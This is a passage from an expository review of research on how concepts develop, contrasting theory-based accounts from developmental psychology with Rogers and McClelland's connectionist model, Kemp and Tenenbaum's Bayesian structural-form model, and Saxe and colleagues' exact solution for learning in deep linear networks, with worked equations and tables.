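Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin made the founding argument for the theory-based view in 1985. They argued that resemblance, the usual explanation, cannot by itself explain why dogs form a sensible category and a random heap of objects does not, because resemblance depends on which properties one counts. A plum and a lawnmower both weigh less than 10,000 kilograms, both weigh less than 10,001 kilograms, and neither can hear, and a long enough list of such properties would make them as alike as one pleases. Murphy and Medin proposed that people's theories select the properties that count. In their other well-known example, a man jumps into a swimming pool fully clothed. We may decide that he is drunk because drunkenness would explain the jump, although people would not normally list jumping into pools as a feature of drunk people.

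People also give the same property more weight in some concepts than in others. Bananas and boomerangs are both usually curved, but Medin and Edward Shoben found in 1988 that people treat the curve as more important to a boomerang. Similarly, in experiments that Jesse Macario published in 1991, preschoolers relied more on colour when they thought unfamiliar objects were food, and more on shape when they thought the objects were toys.

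Frank Keil, whose predicability trees had prompted the comparison between the network and children, supplied another kind of evidence in 1989. He told children about a raccoon that doctors had altered until it looked and smelled like a skunk. Younger children tended to say it was now a skunk, and older ones that it was still a raccoon. When told about a coffeepot remade into a bird feeder, children of all ages accepted that it had become a bird feeder. The older children seemed to believe that something unseen makes an animal what it is, but that artifacts have no such hidden nature.

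In 1994, Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman compared children to scientists. On their account, a child's theory of a domain refers to things the child cannot see, lets the child predict and explain events, and is replaced by a better theory when enough evidence contradicts it.

Rogers and McClelland admired these experiments but criticized the approach behind them. They objected that nobody had explained, in terms of actual processing, what a theory is, how memory stores one, or how it constrains what a person learns. In their view, the approach's principles had mainly served to inspire ingenious experiments. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that people lack theories, because psychologists can have good evidence that people reason about causes long before anyone can build a machine that does so.

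### What infants might be born knowing

In 1992, Elizabeth Spelke and her colleagues published the experiments that bear most directly on the network. They measured how long infants a few months old looked at events that broke physical rules, such as an object that seemed to have passed through a solid surface. The infants looked longer at violations of solidity and continuity, but not at violations of gravity and inertia. Spelke's group concluded that knowledge grows around an unchanging core, and rejected the idea that infants' first conceptions are undifferentiated.

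The network begins with undifferentiated representations, so it treats all objects alike at first. Rogers and McClelland had suggested that infants start the same way and might therefore learn facts true of all objects very quickly. Spelke's finding that infants do better on solidity than on support is awkward for this suggestion, because unsupported objects fall as reliably as solid objects block one another. A learner that simply picks up whatever is true of all objects should do about equally well on both, unless it sees more, or clearer, evidence of solidity. Nobody has run the network on what infants actually see, so the simulations cannot decide the question.

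Rochel Gelman argued that children have innate "skeletal" principles that direct their attention to the causes of movement. With Christine Massey, she showed three- and four-year-olds photographs of unfamiliar animals, statues and wheeled objects, and asked which could go up and down a hill by themselves. The children usually answered correctly, even though some of the statues looked more like familiar animals than some of the animals did. Some children justified their answers by citing parts they could not see. One said that an echidna, a spiny animal whose feet were hidden in the picture, had little legs underneath.

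### Categories that hang together

One answer to Murphy and Medin is that, in Rumelhart's network, a property matters if it varies together with many others. This explains why it doesn't matter that a plum and a lawnmower both weigh less than 10,000 kilograms. Nearly everything a person handles does, so the property hardly varies and its covariance with other properties is close to zero. The same is true of *can grow* in the network, because every item in the training set can grow.

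Rogers and McClelland tested the principle with invented objects, which let them control how often each property occurred. Some properties occurred together across objects, while others were equally common but did not. The network learned the co-occurring properties sooner and grouped the objects by them.

Suppose, for example, that there are eight objects and eight properties, each true of four objects. Four of the properties always occur together, in objects 1 to 4, while each of the other four is uncorrelated with every other property. Each property has a variance of 0.25, so the total is 2. The four coherent properties form a single pattern with a variance of 1, half the total, and each remaining property forms its own pattern with an eighth of the total. The network learns the coherent pattern first because it is four times as strong as any other, whereas an explanation based on frequency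 predicts that the network will learn all eight properties at the same speed.

Coherent covariation explains why some groupings feel natural without assuming that the learner has a theory, but it leaves part of Murphy and Medin's problem unsolved. They asked how a mind selects relevant properties from an unlimited supply, whereas the network receives a short list that the modellers have already selected. Coherent covariation can rank the properties on that list, but it can't explain why the list includes *has feathers* and not *weighs less than 10,001 kilograms*. A perceptual system or an innate bias might make that selection. Coherent covariation also doesn't account for their example of a man who jumps into a swimming pool fully clothed. We infer that he is drunk because drunkenness would explain the jump, not because he shares that property with other drunk people.

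### One property, different weights

A network can also learn to rely on size or colour more in some domains than in others. Rogers and McClelland chose training facts in which size was correlated with other properties among plants (trees were large and flowers small) but not among animals, while brightness was correlated with other properties only among animals. After training, they presented new items with the procedure they had used for the sparrow, which does not change the connection weights. The network grouped new plants by size and new animals by brightness.

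The same connections can let size affect the pattern for a plant much more than the pattern for an animal, because an error changes a pattern only through units that are sensitive at that moment. A unit's sensitivity is 0.25 when its activation is 0.5 but only about 0.02 when its activation is 0.02. Suppose that a hidden unit distinguishes trees from flowers and is almost off for every animal. If a new item looks like a plant and the unit is half on, an error on *big* passes through that unit about thirteen times as strongly as it would if the item looked like an animal.

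The simulation matches Macario's result well, provided that colour really does go with more of the other properties of foods than of toys. The difficulty is that people can change their weighting quickly. Emilie Lin and Murphy (1997) showed people the same drawings of invented tools but told different groups different stories about how a tool worked. The groups then disagreed about which parts an object needed to count as an example of the tool. A few sentences had changed which properties people treated as important, a change that takes the network thousands of training steps. The sentences may have drawn on what these adults had already learned about tools, but the simulation doesn't demonstrate this, because the small network cannot understand a sentence.

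### Believing what no example supports

Children's reports of legs they could not see led Rogers and McClelland to examine the network's mistakes. Partway through training, the network activated *leaves* when given the inputs *pine* and *has*. Pines have needles, and no training fact had paired them with leaves. Psychologists call this kind of mistaken association an illusory correlation. The error disappeared later in training.

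The best guesses that explain the order of learning also explain these errors. No salmon in the training facts can fly, and training corrects the network whenever it predicts that one can. But its best guess that the salmon can fly rises from 0.25 to 0.5 when the animals separate from the plants, and falls to 0 only when the fish separate from the birds. So for a time, more training makes the guess about the salmon worse. The effect is larger when most members of a group have the property. In a group of three flying birds and a penguin, the guess that the penguin can fly reaches 0.75 before the network learns a separate pattern for the penguin.

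So a false belief about a familiar thing can be a by-product of learning broad groups first, without an innate principle or a causal theory. The echidna is weaker evidence for this explanation than it seems, because the children had probably never seen one, and any learner that knew about animals in general would guess that it had legs. The network's error is more surprising, because the network has trained on that item hundreds of times. A close test would ask children about the same familiar animal at several ages, to see whether the false belief rises and then falls.

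### How children come to think of plants as alive

Psychologists' most cited evidence for a change of theory comes from Susan Carey's *Conceptual Change in Childhood* (1985). She taught children that some creature had an unfamiliar internal part and asked what else had one. Four-year-olds who learned this about people readily extended it to other animals, while those who learned it about dogs extended it much less. Four-year-olds were also more likely to extend a fact to bugs if they had learned it about people than if they had learned it about bees. This asymmetry was gone by age ten. Young children also tended to deny that plants are alive. Carey concluded that young children understand animals through a theory of human behaviour, and that they later develop a separate theory of biology that groups animals and plants under one concept, *living thing*.

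Rogers and McClelland imitated the questions by teaching the network a meaningless property. At different stages of training, they taught it that a maple "has a queem" and then tested which other items also activated *queem*. Early in training, the network extended the property to plants in general, and later mainly to trees. This changed because the property spreads to the items whose patterns are similar to the maple's at the time.

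How far people generalize a new fact also depends on the kind of property. Adults assume that a new fact about an animal's insides applies to its relatives, but they don't assume this of a fact about its colour. In the network, the relation unit changes the hidden pattern, so two items can have similar patterns for one question and different patterns for another. All four plants in the original training set have only one answer to "can", *grow*. The network should therefore generalize a new ability easily from the oak to the rose, but it should not generalize a new part as far.

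Neither simulation includes people among its items, so neither can reproduce Carey's finding that young children generalise from humans to other animals. Later evidence suggests that this pattern depends partly on experience. Norbert Ross, Medin and their colleagues reported in 2003 that, of the three groups of American children they tested, only the urban children showed it at an early age. Rural children, including Native American children of the Menominee community, did not. Children who know many people and few animals have more knowledge of humans to reason from. This fits the network's general behaviour, since its knowledge of a domain depends on how much it has trained on it. It fits less well with the idea that every child passes through the same sequence of theories.

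Progressive differentiation only divides groups, so joining plants to animals is harder for the network than separating them. The original eight items are all living, so training on them cannot show the concept *living thing* forming. If the training set also contained rocks and chairs, and plants and animals shared many properties that those things lacked, the network should separate living from non-living things early, which Carey's four-year-olds did not do.

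Rogers and McClelland dealt with this by considering when children learn each kind of fact. A child can see what a thing looks like at every encounter, but seldom learns about its insides or hears that plants need food. They trained a network on facts in which appearance grouped the items one way and the less visible properties consistently grouped them another way. The network first organised its representations by appearance, then later reorganised them around the less visible properties, because those properties were consistent with one another across several relations.

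Gradual learning can therefore produce a reorganisation that looks like a change of theory. But the result depends on the modellers' decision about which facts agree. Carey also claimed more than a regrouping of concepts, because she thought that some of the older child's concepts could not be stated in the younger child's terms. The network's representations change continuously, and nothing marks the point where one set of concepts replaces another. It isn't clear what measurement would settle whether this has happened.

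### Causes and individuals

In 2008, Rogers and McClelland presented their answers to theory-theory in a summary of their book for *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which published it with short commentaries and a reply. Mandler raised her objection about movement in one commentary. In another, Keil and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of neural-network models, called Rogers and McClelland's models underconstrained, incomplete and psychologically implausible.

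Marcus and Keil objected that the network cannot distinguish a cause from a correlation. A barometer's needle falls before a storm, so a network trained on the two will learn to predict one from the other. Someone who knows how a barometer works also knows that pushing the needle down with a finger will not bring rain. To make this distinction, a network would need input showing whether a finger or the air moved the needle, and training that included both cases.

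Rogers and McClelland had devoted a chapter of the book to causal knowledge, treating what an object does to other things as one more property that a learner comes to predict from experience of events. This account has to explain results like those of Gopnik and David Sobel (2000), who used a machine that lit up and played music when certain blocks touched it. Young children often gave the same name to blocks that set off the machine, even when the blocks looked different. They did so less when the experimenter held a block above the machine and set it off by hand. A network could learn that a hand predicts the music as well as a block does, but the children worked it out from a few demonstrations, and a slow learner needs prior experience of a great many similar events to do the same. Keil's raccoon raises the same problem. Older children gave its birth more weight than everything visible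 about it, and covariation explains this only if ancestry predicts an animal's other properties better than its appearance does.

They also objected that the network does not separate individuals from kinds. The book's simulation with individual pets supports this, since the network hardly distinguished Lassie from Laddie. Treating them alike is sensible for predicting what dogs do, but a child with two indistinguishable kittens knows that there are two, and that feeding one leaves the other hungry. Tracking an individual requires a record of where it has been and what has happened to it, which Rumelhart's network lacks. The hippocampal system of the 1995 theory might supply that record, but the simulations leave it out.

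Marcus and Keil also objected that the modellers supplied the facts ready-made, such as the single unit for *move*. In *Extending the Rogers and McClelland Model of Semantic Cognition*, Jain, Lake and Gureckis describe the hand-made features as a well-known limitation that Rogers and McClelland had acknowledged. They adapt the model to work from raw pixels.

Their last objection was that each phenomenon seemed to get its own model. The objection has some merit, since Rogers and McClelland changed the training facts from one simulation to the next. They had written in the preface that they kept the network simple for clarity, and that readers should not mistake its simplifications for properties of the mechanism in the brain. In their reply to the commentaries, they argued at length that whether a departure from the theory is a harmless simplification or a serious flaw depends on what a model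 is for, and that models have uses besides fitting data and making predictions.

That is a reasonable defence of the simulations as demonstrations of a principle, because the architecture and learning rule stayed much the same throughout, and changing the word frequencies was the only way to find out whether they mattered. It is a weaker defence of the claim that the principle explains children's behaviour. Supporting that claim would require measuring the frequencies children encounter and using them in the simulations without adjustment.

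### Meaning, relations and other languages

Denny Borsboom and Ingmar Visser denied that the network has any semantics. In their view, it carries out a statistical sorting procedure that would work equally well on meaningless numbers. A unit labelled *canary* stands for canaries only because the modellers say so. Replacing all the labels with nonsense words would not change the weights or the order of learning.

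The point about labels is correct, but whether it is damaging depends on what a theory of semantic cognition should explain. Rogers and McClelland set out to explain how people perform semantic tasks, such as attributing a property to an object, and a model can do this without settling what makes a thought about canaries a thought about canaries. In their larger theory, the units stand in for what a child sees and hears, which would connect the patterns to the world, but the simulations contain no such connection. Borsboom and Visser's argument would apply equally to most formal models of memory, including Quillian's tree.

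John Opfer and Leonidas Doumas held that people represent a relation as a structure with places for its participants, which lets them see that two situations match even when the things in them differ. Opfer and Robert Siegler had found that five-year-olds who learned that plants, like animals, move towards things they need quickly concluded that plants are alive. A child who makes this inference maps the plant turning to the sun onto the animal walking to its food. Opfer and Doumas argued that the network could not reproduce how quickly and broadly such lessons change children's concepts, because of the way it handles relations.

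In their reply, Rogers and McClelland reported new simulations to show that networks can in principle capture abstract or relational structure. Hinton's family-tree network had also learned matching patterns for English people and their Italian counterparts, which is a kind of analogy. But that network needed 1,500 epochs of training, while Opfer and Siegler's children needed a short lesson. The dispute is therefore better described as one about learning speed, and whether fast relational learning needs mechanisms that a slow network lacks.

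Asifa Majid and Falk Huettig accepted that coherent covariation explains much, but doubted that it explains differences between languages. Speakers of different languages divide the same domain differently. English speakers distinguish *cut*, *break* and *tear*, for instance, while other languages place the boundaries between such events elsewhere. If categories only reflected how properties go together in the world, people who see the same events should sort them in the same way.

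The network can account for part of this, since names are among the attributes it learns to predict. Two networks trained on the same events with different verbs would develop somewhat different representations, which explains how a child acquires the categories of the language around her. The network does not explain why one language came to separate events that another groups together, because that depends on the history of the speakers.

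### Choosing between a tree, a ring and a chain

In a commentary, Charles Kemp and Joshua Tenenbaum defended the kind of explicit structure that Rogers and McClelland had set aside. They argued that models with categories and hierarchies could account for many of the same findings and would give more immediate insight into them. They had just published such a model in *The discovery of structural form* (2008). Quillian's critics had asked where his tree came from, and Kemp and Tenenbaum proposed that a learner can infer from the data that a tree is the right kind of structure. They compared this to Linnaeus recognising that species form a hierarchy and Mendeleev recognising that the properties of the chemical elements repeat periodically.

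The model considers several forms, including groups without further structure, chains, rings, hierarchies and trees. Each form has a simple rule for growing. The model starts with all the objects in a single group and splits groups repeatedly according to the rule, so the rule for a tree produces branches and the rule for a chain keeps everything in a line. It then compares the candidates by Bayes' rule:

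P(S, F | D) ∝ P(D | S) × P(S | F) × P(F)

Here D is the table of objects and their properties, F is a form such as *tree*, and S is one particular structure of that form, such as a tree with birds and fish on separate branches. P(F) is the probability of the form before any data are considered. P(S | F) is higher for simpler structures, so adding a group improves the overall score only if it raises P(D | S) enough to compensate. P(D | S) is high when objects that lie close together in the structure have similar properties. The best explanation is the combination of form and structure with the highest product of these three probabilities.

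The model found a tree for animal species and a chain for the votes of Supreme Court judges, which suggests an ordering from liberal to conservative. It found separate cliques for friendships among prisoners and a dominance order for a troop of monkeys. When it had only a few properties for each animal, it sorted the animals into separate groups, but it switched to a tree when given more, and further properties gave the tree more branches.

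Kemp and Tenenbaum's model also produces something like progressive differentiation. Fine distinctions come late in Rumelhart's network because the weights that carry them grow slowly, and in Kemp and Tenenbaum's model because a few observations do not justify a more complex structure. The two accounts make different predictions about a learner who sees the same facts repeatedly. The network continues to differentiate, whereas the Bayesian model should not change its structure unless it counts each repetition as new evidence.

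Kemp and Tenenbaum suggested that the two approaches might be compatible because they describe the mind at different levels. The neuroscientist David Marr had distinguished the problem a system solves from the steps it uses to solve it and from the physical machinery that carries out those steps. A structured model might describe the problem, while a network might describe the machinery. Rogers and McClelland replied that the approaches differ at all of Marr's levels, starting with their assumptions about what the learner is trying to do.

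The colours in the eight-item training set cut across the tree, and the network learns them alongside the hierarchical patterns without fitting the items to any overall form. A model that organises the items as a tree must treat yellow as a property that arose separately on several branches. This describes well how yellow evolved, but perhaps not how a child thinks about yellow things. However, a tree gives a definite answer about what follows from belonging to a group, which the network only approximates.

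The strongest later criticism of the 2008 model came partly from one of its inventors. Lake, Lawrence and Tenenbaum (2018), in *The emergence of organizing structure in conceptual representation*, noted that it considers only a fixed set of forms and is given all of them in advance, so it does not discover a form such as the ring in the way a scientist might. They replaced the list of forms with a general preference for structures with few connections, which allowed trees, rings and other arrangements to emerge from the data. Their model moves some way towards Rogers and McClelland's position, because the learner finds the form of a domain instead of selecting it from a list, but it keeps explicit links between objects, which Rumelhart's network does not have.

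The objection about causes has lasted better. In 2017 Lake, Tenenbaum and two colleagues argued that machines will not learn as people do until they build causal models of the world and draw on intuitive theories of physics and psychology. Marcus and Keil had taken a similar position against the network. The concept of coherence, however, became more precise once theorists could calculate when a simplified kind of network learns each pattern.

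## 2013–2019: an exact solution for deep linear networks

The eigenvector analysis of 2004 ranked the patterns in the training facts but did not show when a network would learn them. In *Learning hierarchical category structure in deep neural networks* (2013), Andrew Saxe, McClelland and the physicist Surya Ganguli derived a formula for the strength of each pattern in a simplified version of Rumelhart's network at every moment of training. They extended the theory to false beliefs, category coherence and the basic level in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2019; preprint 2018).

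They simplified the network in two ways. They left out the relation units, so the network receives an item and must produce all its properties at once. They also left out the function that squashes a unit's total input into the range from 0 to 1, so a unit's activation is its total input. A network of such units with at least one hidden layer is a deep linear network.

Without the squashing function, the network's answers for all the items are the product W₂W₁, where W₁ is the table of weights from the items to the hidden units and W₂ is the table of weights from the hidden units to the properties. A network with no hidden layer could store the same product in a single table of weights, so the hidden layer adds nothing to what a linear network can compute. But it changes how the network learns, including the order in which it learns things.

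### Averaging many small corrections

The simplest example has four items and seven properties, with the same pattern of ones and zeros that Saxe and colleagues used in their simulations.

| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| can grow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| can move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| can fly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| can swim | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
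| has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After each item, back-propagation changes every weight a little. If the learning rate λ is small, the weights hardly move during an epoch, so the changes over an epoch add up almost as if the weights had stayed still. The total change then depends on the examples only through two summaries. One is the table of associations above, written Σ. The other records how the inputs correlate with one another. Each item has its own input unit, and only one of these is on at a time, so the second summary is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere) and drops out of the equations:

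dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(Σ − W₂W₁)

dW₂/dt = (Σ − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ

Time *t* is measured in units of 1/λ epochs, so with a learning rate of 0.01 one unit is 100 epochs. The term in brackets is the remaining error, which is the difference between the correct table and the network's current answers. The superscript ᵀ marks a table with its rows and columns swapped. In the first equation, the error is multiplied by W₂ before it reaches the item weights, so small forward weights pass back little of it. In the second, the forward weights change little when W₁ activates the hidden units only weakly. Each set of weights therefore limits how fast the other can change, as Rogers and McClelland had found for the weights to *move* and *fly*.

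The averaging doesn't require a child to observe all of a canary's properties at once. In the article's *Supplementary Information*, Saxe and colleagues point out that a learner that sees a random few properties at each encounter, and corrects only its errors on those, makes the same changes on average, but more slowly.

### Splitting the table into modes

The two equations are hard to solve directly because every weight affects many others. Saxe and colleagues simplified them with the singular value decomposition, which splits any table into a sum of simpler tables called modes. Each mode has a weighting *v* for every item, a weighting *u* for every property, and a strength *s*, called its singular value. Each entry of the original table is the sum of *s* × *u* × *v* over all the modes.

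The number of properties that items share determines the modes. The canary has three properties, and it shares two of them with the salmon, one with the oak and one with the rose. For the three modes below, multiplying each count by the sign of that item's weight and adding the results gives the square of the singular value. If all four items have the same positive weight, the sum is 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7. If the animals are positive and the plants negative, it is 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. If the canary is positive, the salmon negative and the plants zero, it is 3 − 2 = 1. The singular values are therefore √7, √3 and 1.

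| Mode | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose | Singular value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| what all items have in common | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | √7 ≈ 2.65 |
| animals against plants | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | √3 ≈ 1.73 |
| canary against salmon | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| oak against rose | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1 |

The property weightings match the item weightings. In the mode that separates animals from plants, *move* has a weighting of 0.58 and *roots* has −0.58, while *fly* and *swim* have 0.29 each because only animals fly or swim. *Grow* has a weighting of zero, since it doesn't help tell the groups apart. The first mode doesn't separate the items, and it had no counterpart in the 2004 analysis, which subtracted each property's average before looking for patterns.

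### How a mode grows

If the starting weights are small and random, the modes hardly interfere with one another, and the network learns each one almost as if the others did not exist. Two numbers then describe the network's progress on a mode. The first, *c*, measures how strongly the item weights W₁ carry the mode, and the second, *d*, measures how strongly the forward weights W₂ carry it. They change according to

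dc/dt = d(s − cd) and dd/dt = c(s − cd)

The product *a* = *cd* is the mode's current strength in the network's answers, and *s* is the strength it should reach. Small starting weights make *c* and *d* roughly equal, and the two equations then reduce to one:

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Growth is slow at first because *a* is small, and slow again at the end because *s* − *a* is small. It is fastest when the mode is at half strength. The solution is an S-shaped curve that starts at a small value a₀ and rises to *s*:

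a(t) = s·e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/a₀)

It reaches half strength at the time

t = ln(s/a₀ − 1) / (2s)

For the mode that separates animals from plants, *s* is 1.73. If a₀ is 0.001, the logarithm in the formula is ln(1,731), or about 7.46, and dividing by 3.46 gives 2.15 units of time. The table lists the times for the other modes, calculated the same way, and the times for a network with no hidden layer.

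| Mode | Singular value | Half strength, one hidden layer | Half strength, no hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| what all items have in common | 2.65 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| animals against plants | 1.73 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| canary against salmon, oak against rose | 1 | 3.5 | 0.7 |

With a hidden layer, the time a mode takes to grow from a small value ε to within ε of its full strength is about

(1/s) × ln(s/ε)

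The logarithm varies little from one mode to another, so the learning time is roughly proportional to 1/*s*. In the example, it is 3.0 units for the strongest mode, 4.3 for the second and 6.9 for the weakest two.

The same formula describes the hidden layer. An item's hidden pattern has one coordinate for each mode, equal to √*a* times the item's weighting in that mode. The actual pattern may be a rotated version of this, but rotation leaves all distances unchanged. At time 2.5, the canary's pattern is about 1.2 from the oak's and 0.5 from the salmon's. By the end of training, the distances are about 1.7 and 1.4. The canary and the salmon therefore move away from the plants together and separate from each other later, like the branching paths Rogers and McClelland had plotted.

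These coordinates also determine how far the network extends a new fact. Suppose it learns that the canary has some new property, and only the weights from the hidden units to that property change. At time 2, the network extends the property to the salmon at 0.94 of its strength for the canary, and to the oak at 0.57. By the end of training, these figures have fallen to 0.37 and 0.14. Saxe and colleagues compare this narrowing to the way children extend new facts to fewer things as they grow older. Rogers and McClelland had already found the narrowing in simulations with the meaningless property *queem*.

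The derivation assumes that the modes are completely separate, which is only approximately true when the starting weights are random. In 2013 Saxe and colleagues therefore tested the predictions by training ten networks from different random weights on artificial data with 10,000 properties. The strengths of the modes closely followed the predicted curves.

### Why the hidden layer produces stages

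In a network with no hidden layer, the strength *b* of a mode changes according to

db/dt = s − b

If the mode starts at zero, the solution is b = s(1 − e^(−t)). At any moment, every mode has reached the same fraction of its full strength, 63% at time 1 and 95% at time 3. The network therefore learns to distinguish the canary from the salmon at the same pace as it learns to distinguish animals from plants. Such a network learns each association between an item and a property separately.

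The hidden layer adds the factor *a* to the growth equation, so a mode grows in proportion to the strength it already has. Strong modes get ahead, while weak ones stay near zero for a long time. This also makes learning look as if it happens in stages. The rapid part of a mode's growth lasts about 2/*s* time units, or 1.2 for the animal–plant mode, however small the starting weights are. Smaller starting weights lengthen the wait before it. If the animal–plant mode starts at 0.000001 instead of 0.001, it reaches half strength at time 4.1 instead of 2.2. As the starting weights approach zero, the rapid part becomes arbitrarily short compared with the wait.

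Psychologists had long reported that children's performance can stay the same for a long time and then improve quickly. The linear network shows the same pattern, although the facts, the learning rule and the learning rate never change. But the wait before improvement grows only logarithmically as the starting weights shrink, so making them a thousand times smaller doesn't double it. Very sharp stages therefore require extremely small starting weights, and nobody knows what the equivalent quantity is in a child's brain.

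More hidden layers make less difference than the first. For a network with L layers of weights, Saxe and colleagues derive

da/dt = L(s − a) × a^(2 − 2/L)

With L = 1 the last factor is 1, which corresponds to a network with no hidden layer, and with L = 2 it is *a*. With L = 5 it is *a* to the power 1.6, and the curve is still S-shaped. After choosing a suitable learning rate for each depth, they found that extra layers slow learning modestly. They also trained a network with four hidden layers on hierarchical data. All four layers showed the same hierarchy, more strongly nearer the output, so the network did not store broad and narrow distinctions in separate layers.

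### Why the salmon can fly for a while

The theory also accounts exactly for illusory correlations. The network's answer for an item and a property is the sum of every mode's contribution. At full strength, the first mode contributes 0.25 to "salmon can fly", because one of the four items can fly. The animal–plant mode adds another 0.25, because one of the two animals can. The mode that separates the canary from the salmon contributes −0.5, which brings the total to 0, the correct answer.

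The answer therefore moves first toward 0.25, then toward 0.5, and finally falls to 0. These are the best guesses from the earlier account of coherent covariation, and the formula shows how closely the network follows them.

| Time | All-items mode | Animal–plant mode | Canary–salmon mode | Answer to "salmon can fly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 2% | 1% | 0.02 |
| 2 | 94% | 37% | 5% | 0.30 |
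| 3 | 100% | 95% | 29% | 0.34 |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 75% | 0.13 |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 96% | 0.02 |

The answer peaks at about 0.38, near time 2.6. It doesn't reach 0.5 because the third mode starts to grow before the second has finished. With a starting strength of 0.000001, the modes would overlap less and the peak would be about 0.48.

Errors like this should be common, since they can happen wherever two modes push an answer in opposite directions. The error on whether a salmon can fly rises for a time because the changes that reduce the total error fastest at that stage also make this one answer worse. The total error over all items and properties never rises. The illusion lasts longer when the singular values of the two modes are further apart.

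Without a hidden layer, the three contributions grow together and cancel throughout training, so the answer for the salmon stays close to 0. Saxe and colleagues prove that such a network cannot show an illusory correlation, because each of its answers moves steadily towards the correct value.

They relate these errors to children's false beliefs that could not have come from experience, such as the belief that worms have bones. The proof makes the comparison more precise by tying the errors to a learner that shares internal representations between items. It doesn't show that children's errors have this cause, since a child might guess from what is true of most animals, as with the echidna's legs.

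### Why broader splits are stronger

The order of learning depends on the singular values, so the theory also has to explain why broad distinctions have larger ones. In the example, this follows from how the table was filled in. For a more general answer, Saxe and colleagues generated data with a process that resembles evolution. Each property starts at the root of a tree as +1 (present) or −1 (absent), with equal probability. As it passes down the tree, its sign flips with a small probability on each branch. The items are the tips of the branches. The properties are generated independently of one another.

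Two items that separated recently have had few chances to differ. Their similarity is the average product of their property values. In a tree with eight items, two branches at every fork and a flip probability of 0.1, the similarity is 0.64 for two birds, 0.41 for a bird and a fish, and 0.26 for a bird and a plant. An item's similarity to itself is 1.

The square of the singular value for a split is proportional to an item's total similarity to its own side, minus its total similarity to the other side. For a canary, the calculations are:

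| Split | Similarity to own side | Similarity to other side | Difference | Relative singular value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animals from plants | 1 + 0.64 + 2 × 0.41 = 2.46 | 4 × 0.26 = 1.05 | 1.41 | 1.19 |
| birds from fish | 1 + 0.64 = 1.64 | 2 × 0.41 = 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| canary from robin | 1 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The network should need about twice as long to separate the canary from the robin as to separate animals from plants.

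The broader split always wins in such a tree. Subtracting the difference for birds and fish from the difference for animals and plants gives

n × (similarity of a bird to a fish − similarity of a bird to a plant)

where *n* is the number of animals, four in this case. A bird is always more similar to a fish than to a plant, because the bird and the fish separated later, so the result is always positive. The same argument applies at every level. If each category has many subcategories, the time needed to learn a level grows roughly with the square root of the number of categories at that level. In a tree with ten branches at each fork, each level would take about three times as long as the one above it, provided that similarity falls by equal steps.

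On this basis, Saxe and colleagues call progressive differentiation an inevitable consequence of training deep networks on hierarchical data. The claim holds for the networks and data covered by the proof, but the proof doesn't show that the things children encounter have a hierarchical structure.

The singular value decomposition works on any table, so the theory also covers data without a hierarchy. For items arranged in a ring, with neighbours most alike, the modes are waves around the ring. The network learns the longest waves first, so it separates opposite sides of the ring before neighbours. Unlike Kemp and Tenenbaum's model, the network does not need a list of possible forms to choose from.

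The modes also depend on the whole table, so giving other items a new property can change the categories the salmon belongs to. Saxe and colleagues add one property to the four-item example, such as bright colouring, which only the canary and the rose have. The first two modes keep roughly their old form. The third now separates the two bright items from the two dull ones, with a singular value of 1.36, and the fourth groups the canary with the oak and the salmon with the rose.

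### How small a category can be

Many psychologists have held that a good category is a group of things that share many features and differ from other things. As a definition, this is circular, because one has to know which things belong to the category to know which features matter, and vice versa.

The linear network learns the item and property weightings together. An item's weighting in a mode is a sum of its properties, weighted by the property weightings of the same mode. A property's weighting is likewise a weighted sum over the items. Saxe and colleagues use an item's weighting to measure how typical it is. By this measure, a sparrow is a more typical bird than a penguin because it has more of the properties with large weightings on the bird side.

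They then asked when a network can find a category that noise partly hides. Suppose a table has Nₒ items and N_f features, and a category consists of Kₒ of the items and K_f of the features. Within the category, each item has each feature with probability *p*. Everywhere else in the table, the probability is *q*. How well the network recovers the category depends on a single number, the category's coherence:

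C = SNR × KₒK_f / √(NₒN_f), where SNR = (p − q)² / (q(1 − q))

SNR stands for signal-to-noise ratio. If C is 1 or less, the strongest pattern in the table is unrelated to the category, and the network doesn't find the category. Above 1, the network recovers the category better as C rises.

Saxe and colleagues give the example of a table with 1,000 items and 1,600 features. The square root of 1,000 × 1,600 is about 1,265. The SNR is 1 if, for example, a feature occurs with probability 0.4 inside the category and 0.1 outside it. At that SNR, a category of 40 items and 40 features has a coherence of 1,600 / 1,265 ≈ 1.26, which is above the threshold, and a category of 35 items and 35 features has a coherence of 0.97, which is below it.

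They describe the threshold as strikingly permissive and say that the network can easily learn the category of 40. That is true of detecting it, but their formula gives a more modest result for accuracy. For very large tables, the correlation *r* between the network's item weightings and true membership of the category satisfies

r² = 1 − (1 + gC) / (C(C + g)), where g = √(Nₒ/N_f)

For the category of 40, this gives a correlation of only about 0.48. If the features occurred with probability 0.7 inside the category instead of 0.4, the SNR would be 4, the coherence about 5.1 and the correlation about 0.91.

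The threshold turns a vague idea into something one can calculate, and it explains why red things that cannot swim make a poor category. They share few other features, so K_f is tiny. The formula applies to a category that overlaps no others and, like the 2004 account, assumes that the learner already has a list of features.

### When the middle level wins

For nested categories, Saxe and colleagues define a category's coherence as the singular value of the mode that separates it from its neighbours. In the evolutionary tree, *animal* is more coherent than *bird*, and *bird* is more coherent than *canary*, so coherence in this tree can't explain an advantage for the basic level. They looked for a pattern of similarities that could explain one.

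They found that the network can learn the basic level first if items in neighbouring basic-level categories have negative similarity, meaning that one tends to have the features the other lacks. Negative similarity between birds and fish strengthens the mode that separates them and weakens the one that separates animals from plants, because the animals now have less in common.

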